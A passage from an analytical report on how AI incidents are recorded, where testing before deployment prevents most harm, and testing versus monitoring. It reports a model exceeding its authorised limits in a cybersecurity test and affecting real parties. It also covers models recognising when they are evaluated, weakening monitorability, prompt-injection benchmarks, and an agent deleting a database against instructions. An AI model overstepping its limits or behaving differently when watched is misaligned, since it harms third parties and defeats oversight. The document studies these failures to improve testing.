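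Crash reports can miss other kinds of failure. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA saw a "clear pattern" of this interference. A car that blocks an ambulance may delay a patient's treatment without crashing. If a regulator requires reports of only one kind of harm, that harm may look like the main problem.

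NHTSA has no standard federal test of how well a driverless system drives, but it is considering one. A planned rule listed by OMB, the White House budget office, would seek comment on objective, repeatable tests of driving skills. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes wider government work on how these cars should behave on the road. If the tests come into force while the reporting rule stays the same, researchers will be better able to tell whether testing reduces crashes.

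### Separating prevention from detection

A change in a reporting rule can help researchers separate recording from danger, because it immediately changes the chance that an incident is recorded, while the danger usually changes slowly. A sudden drop in reports when a rule is loosened is therefore mostly a change in recording. Researchers can compare reports from the weeks before and after, ideally including a category of serious crashes that companies had to report under both versions of the rule.

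Ignoring a change in reporting rules can mislead. Mengesha and colleagues took the 43% fall in crash reports per mile between 2024 and 2025 as a likely sign of safer cars. But NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes in June 2025. If 60% of that year's miles came after the change, removing about 70% of reports from then on would be enough to explain the whole fall. That is a large share, but Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the older crashes too minor for a person to report. The cars may well have become safer, but the fall in reports is weaker evidence of that than it appears.

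If closer oversight increases reports of minor problems while deaths and serious injuries stay level or fall, the likely explanation is better detection. Severe harms usually become known regardless of oversight, but the number of minor harms recorded depends heavily on reporting rules. In the IIHS study, only 16% of reported crashes without injuries were serious enough that a person would have told the police, compared with 45% of those with minor injuries and all six with serious injuries.

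Waymo's figures for serious injuries are useful for this reason. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its human benchmark, without any correction for unreported crashes. But the comparison is based on few cases, since the figures imply only about three such crashes against an expected 58.

The same test is inconclusive for TruDi, the surgical navigation system. If hospitals had only become more willing to report small problems after its seller added AI, injuries should have made up a smaller share of the reports, but the share stayed at roughly one in ten. But there was only one injury report before the change, which is far too few for a comparison, and more operations would have increased reports of both injuries and small problems.

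Overlap between databases can reveal how many incidents all of them missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease. If two databases find incidents independently, the estimated total is:

**total incidents = (incidents in A × incidents in B) ÷ incidents in both**

Suppose database A has 60 incidents, B has 50, and 15 appear in both. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 15, or 200, although the two databases contain only 95 different incidents between them. If a new reporting rule doubled the number of records but the estimated total stayed at 200, the rule would have improved detection without changing how many incidents occurred.

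The independence assumption is a problem for AI incidents because two databases that draw on the same newspapers will contain many of the same events. If the overlap in the example were 40 instead of 15, the estimate would drop to 75, even if the true total were still 200. The method would work better with sources that collect reports of failures in different ways, such as hospital complaints and insurance claims. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents across three databases to remove duplicates, so their data could provide a starting point, but all three databases rely largely on press coverage.

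Random audits avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on complaints. For example, an auditor could compare 1,500 randomly chosen AI-drafted medical notes from a hospital group with recordings of the appointments and find harmful errors in 15, or 1%. The true share would probably lie between about 0.6% and 1.6%. If the group used a million such notes a year, roughly 6,000 to 16,000 would contain harmful errors, even if few were reported.

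The studies of invented references in academic papers came close to this approach, because software checked the papers whether or not a reader had complained. Such an audit measures the harm separately from the chance that someone records it, but it doesn't show whether oversight reduces the harm.

A regulator can find out whether closer oversight raises or lowers the count by choosing at random whom to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that had received random safety inspections with 409 similar ones that had not. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injuries was 26% lower.

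The researchers counted workers' compensation claims rather than the injuries firms recorded in their safety logs. Inspectors check those logs, so an inspection can lead a firm to record more injuries even if fewer people get hurt. Inspections are less likely to affect compensation claims in this way, though counting claims misses injured workers who never file one.

Nobody seems to have done the same for AI, but bank regulators would be well placed to try. They could randomly choose which lenders' models to examine closely, then compare the two groups' later lending decisions. US mortgage lenders already have to file data on applicants and decisions, so the comparison would not depend on who complained or what examiners wrote in confidential reports. This kind of test would be harder for hospital note-taking tools, because nobody yet collects an independent record of their errors.

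## Where would testing before deployment prevent the most harm?

Testing before deployment prevents the most harm where AI makes many decisions with serious consequences, few people catch its errors, and someone will act on the test's results. Of the five uses compared in the rough figures below, tools that help insurers deny claims rank first and AI that guides factory robots ranks last. Legal research ranks fourth, though it has far more recorded incidents than either. The figures are too uncertain to settle the order of the first four.

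### A priority score

Multiplying exposure by the failure rate gives the number of errors an AI system makes in a year. Downstream checks, such as a lawyer looking up a citation, stop some of them. The errors that get through, multiplied by the average harm each one does, give the total harm. A test can prevent only the part of that harm that comes from faults it reveals, and only if the deployer then fixes, restricts or drops the system. Subtracting the cost of the test gives a priority score:

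**priority score = exposure × failure rate × harm per failure × share missed by downstream checks × share a test would reveal × chance that the result changes the deployment − cost of testing**

Comparing injuries, lost money and unfair refusals requires a common unit. The examples here use dollars, which means putting a price on harm to people. The cost of testing includes the testers' time and any delay to a system that would have helped people. The score also assumes that the deployer replaces a faulty system with something better. A hospital that switches off a poor sepsis alert gains little if its doctors then miss the same patients.

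*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to decide when someone should step in while an AI agent is working. Human review is worthwhile if the loss it is likely to avoid at least equals its extra cost.

The priority score does not include the probability that a harm is recorded. One of the two imaginary sectors had 20 recorded incidents and the other had two, but both had 100 actual harms, so they have the same score if the other inputs are the same. A low count of recorded incidents is therefore no reason to give a sector low priority.

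Incident records can still help testers indirectly, by providing some evidence about failure rates and ideas about what to test. A company that expects bad publicity may also be more willing to act on a poor test result.

### Five uses compared

The table applies the score to five large deployers over one year: a law firm, a hospital group, a health insurer, a lender and a car factory. A dagger (†) marks every input that is invented or depends on an invented one.

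| | Legal research | Clinical risk score | Claim denial | Credit scoring | Robot guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 100,000 answers† | 5,000 patients with sepsis† | 20,000 denials† | 100,000 applications† | 5 million movements† |
| Failure rate | 20% | 67% | 30%† | 2.5%† | 0.1%† |
| Share missed by downstream checks | 2%† | 2%† | Two-thirds† | 95%† | 1 in 250,000† |
| Harm per failure | $3,000 | $100,000† | $5,000† | $1,000† | $500,000† |
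| Total harm without a test | $1.2 million† | $6.7 million† | $20 million† | $2.4 million† | $10,000† |
| Share a test would reveal | 80%† | 70%† | 60%† | 90%† | 50%† |
| Chance the result changes the deployment | 50%† | 40%† | 20%† | 50%† | 80%† |
| Cost of testing | $50,000† | $200,000† | $300,000† | $100,000† | $100,000† |
| **Priority score** | **$0.4 million** | **$1.7 million** | **$2.1 million** | **$1.0 million** | **−$0.1 million** |

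Only three inputs are based on direct evidence, and all three are imperfect. The 20% for legal research is near the bottom of the 17% to 33% range that Stanford researchers found in older products. The $3,000 is the median sum in Vaquill's count of US court cases, so it covers only errors that courts caught. The 67% is the share of sepsis patients that Epic's original model missed at one hospital.

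For claim denial, the insurer's tool contributes to 20,000 denials, of which 6,000 are wrong. Appeals reverse about a tenth of all denials, as they did across Medicare Advantage in 2023. If every reversal corrects an error, appeals fix 2,000 of the wrong denials and leave 4,000. At $5,000 each, the remaining wrong denials do $20 million of harm. A test would reveal the cause of 60% of that harm, and the insurer would have a 20% chance of acting on the finding, so the test would prevent $2.4 million of harm on average. Subtracting the test's $300,000 cost gives a score of $2.1 million.

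Robot guidance has a negative score because cages and other safeguards stop almost every bad movement from hurting anyone. With these inputs, the factory would have one injury every 50 years. The score covers only injuries, so a test might still be worthwhile if it also reduced spoiled parts.

The next table varies one uncertain input for each use and keeps the others as they were. All the ranges are invented.

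| Use | Input varied | Range | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim denial | Share of denials that are wrong | 10% to 60% | −$0.3 million to $5.7 million |
| Clinical risk score | Share of the model's misses that doctors also miss | 0.5% to 5% | $0.3 million to $4.5 million |
| Credit scoring | Harm per wrongly refused applicant | $300 to $3,000 | $0.2 million to $3.1 million |
| Legal research | Share of errors that lawyers miss | 1% to 10% | $0.2 million to $2.4 million |
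| Robot guidance | Share of bad movements that injure someone | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 2,500 | −$0.1 million to $0.3 million |

Claim denial loses first place if any of the next three uses is at the top of its range. Even legal research can overtake it. When only one input changes at a time, the only result that holds throughout is that robot guidance never ranks above fourth. That result depends on safeguards such as a cage. Without one, a robot could be near the top of its range, and testing it would then be worth the cost.

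The order also depends on whether time or money is scarce. A regulator with time for only one test should choose the use with the highest score. If money is the constraint, it should rank uses by the harm prevented per dollar spent on testing, which is about $11 for credit scoring, $10 for legal research, $9 for the clinical score and $8 for claim denial. These four uses are almost tied on that measure, and claim denial drops to fourth.

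The chance that someone acts on the result matters as much as the quality of the test. An insurer has less reason to fix wrongful denials than a factory has to fix a robot that hurts its workers, because denials save the insurer money. If a regulator's rule raised the chance of action from 20% to 50%, the score for claim denial would rise from $2.1 million to $5.7 million. A test that revealed 90% of the harm instead of 60% would raise it to only $3.3 million.

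Liability insurers could provide another incentive. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers base premiums on performance tests, since AI changes too fast for past losses to be a good guide. A deployer whose system tested badly would then pay more for cover until it fixed the problem. Several contributors to their report work for insurers and would benefit from a larger market for AI cover, though that doesn't change how the incentive would work.

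### When uncertainty is a reason to test

Suppose an insurer uses two tools. It knows that tool A does $10 million of harm to patients a year. Tool B is equally likely to do no harm or $20 million of harm a year, so its expected harm is also $10 million. Having doctors decide every case would prevent the harm from either tool but would cost $12 million per tool. If we weigh that cost against the expected harm to patients, neither tool is worth replacing on the present evidence.

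Testing tool A would change nothing. Testing tool B has a 50% chance of revealing $20 million of harm, and switching to doctors would then save $8 million. Testing tool B is therefore worth up to $4 million, even though the two tools have the same expected harm.

Uncertainty is a reason to test only if the test can reduce it and the answer could change what someone does. A test could greatly reduce the uncertainty about claim denial, whose score has the widest range because nobody knows what share of denials is wrong. For example, independent doctors could review 200 past cases in which the tool would have recommended ending coverage. If they disagreed with 30% of the recommendations, the true share would probably be between 24% and 37%, which would rule out both ends of the score's current range.

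The uncertainty about credit scoring is harder to reduce by testing the model, because it comes from not knowing how much a wrongful refusal harms the applicant. Interviewing people who were refused credit would reveal more about that harm.

This is an argument for testing claim decisions early, even though they nearly tie with the other uses. The argument fails if the insurer would keep its tool whatever the test found. The second condition is harder to meet for claim denial, so a regulator might do better to decide, before paying for the test, what the insurer must do after a bad result.

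### Do tests predict failures in use?

A test can also give a misleadingly good result. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), an Oxford-led trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify the underlying condition and choose what to do about it. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or a source of their choice. The chatbots did well when given the scenarios directly, but the participants who used them did not.

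The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. Participants often gave the chatbots incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbots sometimes gave misleading answers, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2026). Neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations had predicted these problems. A company that tested its chatbot only on exam questions or simulated patients could therefore have released it without finding them.

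All three chatbots date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the gap between how well chatbots perform alone and with users may have changed. But the trial is still good evidence that testing without users can miss failures that involve them.

The same could be true of legal research. If experts write the test questions but hurried lawyers ask vaguer ones, the test might reveal 20% of the harm instead of 80%, which would lower the priority score from about $430,000 to $70,000. Local data can matter as much as users do. Epic's sepsis model, for example, performed much worse on Michigan's patients than Epic had reported.

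Some tests find serious faults. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models had taken unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests. One was Claude Mythos 5, a general-purpose Anthropic model that AISI had asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that the incident was serious but caused no real-world harm.

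Written questions would probably have missed this fault, because it appeared when the model could take a series of actions with real tools. But the test also put outsiders at risk, because AISI had left the model's internet access on. This was AISI's standard practice at the time, but it has since stopped doing so. The harm a test might cause should count against its benefits.

AISI ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases, so the nine failures do not show how often it would misbehave for ordinary customers. The test also did not cover a hospital's or a bank's own system.

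The number of runs limits what a test can find. Nine failures in 43 runs suggest a true failure rate between 11% and 35% under those conditions. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of showing up in 43. AISI would have needed about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Some models also recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a pre-release test in which, in 96% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Its good behaviour in that test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

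### Turning incidents into tests

Although incident counts are a poor guide to where to test, individual incidents can help testers decide what to look for. Kumar and colleagues designed their Agent Incident Registry partly for this purpose. For each incident, they record the kind of system, what triggered the failure, how independently the system acted and what happened next. Testers can describe their own test cases in the same terms, then look for kinds of failure that are in the registry but missing from their tests.

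Kumar and colleagues tried this on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. Each test hides an attacker's instruction in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and checks whether the agent obeys it.

| | InjecAgent tests | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,054 test cases | 487 records |
| Kinds of system covered | 3 of 12 | 12 |
| Failures without an attacker | 0 | 92, of which 87 did real harm |

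An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a customer's database without an attacker. To find that kind of fault, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the agent's workload, its permissions and the state of the system it works on. For example, a tester could recreate the Replit failure on a copy of a database by telling the agent not to change anything, giving it a task that seems to require a change, and then checking whether the data were still there.

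Hospitals could test clinical software the same way. The daily share of patients who set off sepsis alerts more than doubled when COVID-19 arrived, so a hospital could replay its old records with a simulated wave of a new infection before it switches on a new alert system.

The registry would help little with credit scoring or claim denial, because it excludes conventional models that rank people or decide who is eligible for something. That exclusion covers most credit models and may cover tools such as nH Predict. Someone would have to build a similar collection from lawsuits and regulatory settlements. One test, based on Earnest's case, could check whether a lender's model treats an applicant's college as a reason to refuse a loan.

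The method also can't find gaps unless they match incidents somebody has made public. If nobody has reported a certain kind of error in AI-written medical notes, comparing tests with incidents won't reveal that the tests leave it out. Kumar and colleagues also warn against using the number of records of each kind to set testing priorities, for the same reason that sector counts are misleading.

### Should testers rank sectors or tasks?

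Ranking sectors is useful because regulators mostly oversee particular sectors, and the same error can be trivial in one and deadly in another. The most thorough attempt to rank sectors by their vulnerability to AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which used the Delphi method. Experts gave ratings anonymously, saw other experts' ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in late 2025.

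The experts rated healthcare as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI. They typically rated manufacturing only two or three out of five, partly because it uses less AI. They agreed most about the sectors they rated highest and lowest.

These ratings cover only part of the priority score. The study covered how dangerous each risk was but not which remedies would work or what they would cost, and it states that its ranking is not a cost-benefit analysis. Finance received a high rating partly because of fraud and scams, which testing a bank's credit model would not prevent.

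A sector ranking also hides differences between tasks. A regulator who put manufacturing last because of its low rating might be right about caged robots but wrong about a camera that checks brake parts for cracks. In health insurance, the insurer loses money when software wrongly approves a claim, so it will look for that error, but a wrongful denial harms the patient, who may not be able to prove it.

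It makes more sense to rank tasks than sectors, and then use sectors to decide who should require the tests. An insurance regulator, unlike a workplace safety agency, can order an insurer to review a sample of denials. The EU AI Act already classifies specific uses of AI, such as credit scoring, as high-risk instead of treating all of finance that way.

Ranking tasks is difficult mainly because there are so many. A large hospital may use dozens of AI products, and estimating seven inputs for each would take a lot of work. Staff could shorten the list by first setting aside any use whose errors are easy to catch or fix, and then estimate the full score only for the rest.

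### Test the general model once, or every deployment?

Many products run on a few general-purpose models. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments depend on just three providers, so a fault in one model can affect thousands of customers. Testing that model once takes much less work than having each customer look for the same fault. Experts in the Delphi study assigned the most responsibility for reducing AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable but the least able to prevent harm.

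The argument for testing each deployment is that the same model can do very different amounts of damage in different places. A wrong command from an agent may do no harm in a test environment but could be disastrous in a bank's payment system. Xu and colleagues modelled this with simulated customers of an insurer that covers AI agents. When the insurer charged all users of the same product one price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. Because the customers were simulated, only the direction of the result is informative.

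Xu and colleagues also prove that information about the customer makes a forecast of losses more accurate only if customers with the same product have different expected losses. By the same reasoning, testing every deployment separately is wasteful if the deployments are all alike. Fifty law firms that ask the same research tool similar questions can learn from one test, but hospitals with different patients and staff may each need their own.

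The benefit of testing also depends on the size of the firm. Suppose a small law firm asks its research tool 1,000 questions a year. With the other inputs the same as for the large firm, a test would prevent $4,800 of harm, far less than its $50,000 cost. If 100 such firms shared one test of the product, it would prevent $480,000 of harm. Bar associations or the companies that sell research tools could organise the shared test, and each firm would then need only a cheap check that its lawyers look up citations before filing.

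Testing general-purpose models would also miss much of the AI discussed here, because Epic's sepsis model, nH Predict and Earnest's credit models are specialised tools. For products that do use a general model, it works best if the provider or a public institute tests the shared model once and deployers test what differs in their own setting, such as their data, users and permissions.

If providers and deployers divide the testing, each may assume the other has tested the important part. This risk is greater if deployers rely on their suppliers' assurances, as most firms in the British financial survey did. A deployer could reduce it by asking the provider which conditions it tested, then checking which of its own uses fall outside them.

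### Test beforehand or monitor afterwards?

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue for monitoring AI systems after deployment. They wrote the report for the US standards agency, NIST, after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They point out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings and can't reproduce all the ways people will use a system. The same system may also give different answers to the same question. Monitoring can reveal problems that testers did not anticipate, which developers can then add to the next round of tests.

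The report also explains why monitoring is hard. A hospital and a bank need to measure different things, so a tool built for one may not suit the other. Detailed logs can expose private information. Monitoring takes money and trained staff, and companies under competitive pressure may neglect it. Some workshop participants were unsure what to do after finding an anomaly. Another complained that efforts to track incidents depend heavily on news coverage, a dependence that also distorts the public databases.

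Most of this evidence is expert opinion and published case studies. It supports the view that monitoring is necessary and often poorly done, but does not show how much harm monitoring prevents compared with testing.

Suppose a fault in a clinical tool harms ten patients a month, and monitoring takes six months to detect it. With monitoring alone, 60 patients would be harmed. A test before deployment that had a 70% chance of revealing the fault would spare 42 of them on average. If the test had only a 10% chance, it would spare six on average, and monitoring would provide most of the benefit, because without it the fault might continue for years.

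Testing before deployment matters most when harm is severe or permanent and a test has a good chance of revealing the fault. For example, developers should learn the limits of a robot that can crush someone from tests rather than from accidents. Monitoring after deployment matters more when faults are rare, when conditions change, or when people use a product in ways its makers did not expect. It can also catch changes to a system already in use, such as those made at Two Sigma.

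However, monitoring AI agents may become less reliable. AISI found that several properties that let people or other AI systems detect an agent's misbehaviour are weakening in newer models. This is a reason to both test agents before deployment and monitor them afterwards, since monitoring may also miss a fault that testing missed.

Deployers can sometimes test a tool in real conditions without its errors causing harm. A hospital can run a sepsis alert silently for a few months, so that the software scores real patients but staff don't see the scores. Researchers can then compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. An insurer could do the same with a tool like nH Predict while doctors continued to make every decision. A silent trial doesn't show how staff would react to the tool, so the hospital or insurer would still need to watch closely when people started using it.

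In credit scoring, ordinary testing and monitoring don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans, because a lender sees repayment only from the people it accepts. To find out, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would narrowly reject, and see how many repay. Some of those loans would go bad, and the lender should count the losses as part of the cost of the test.
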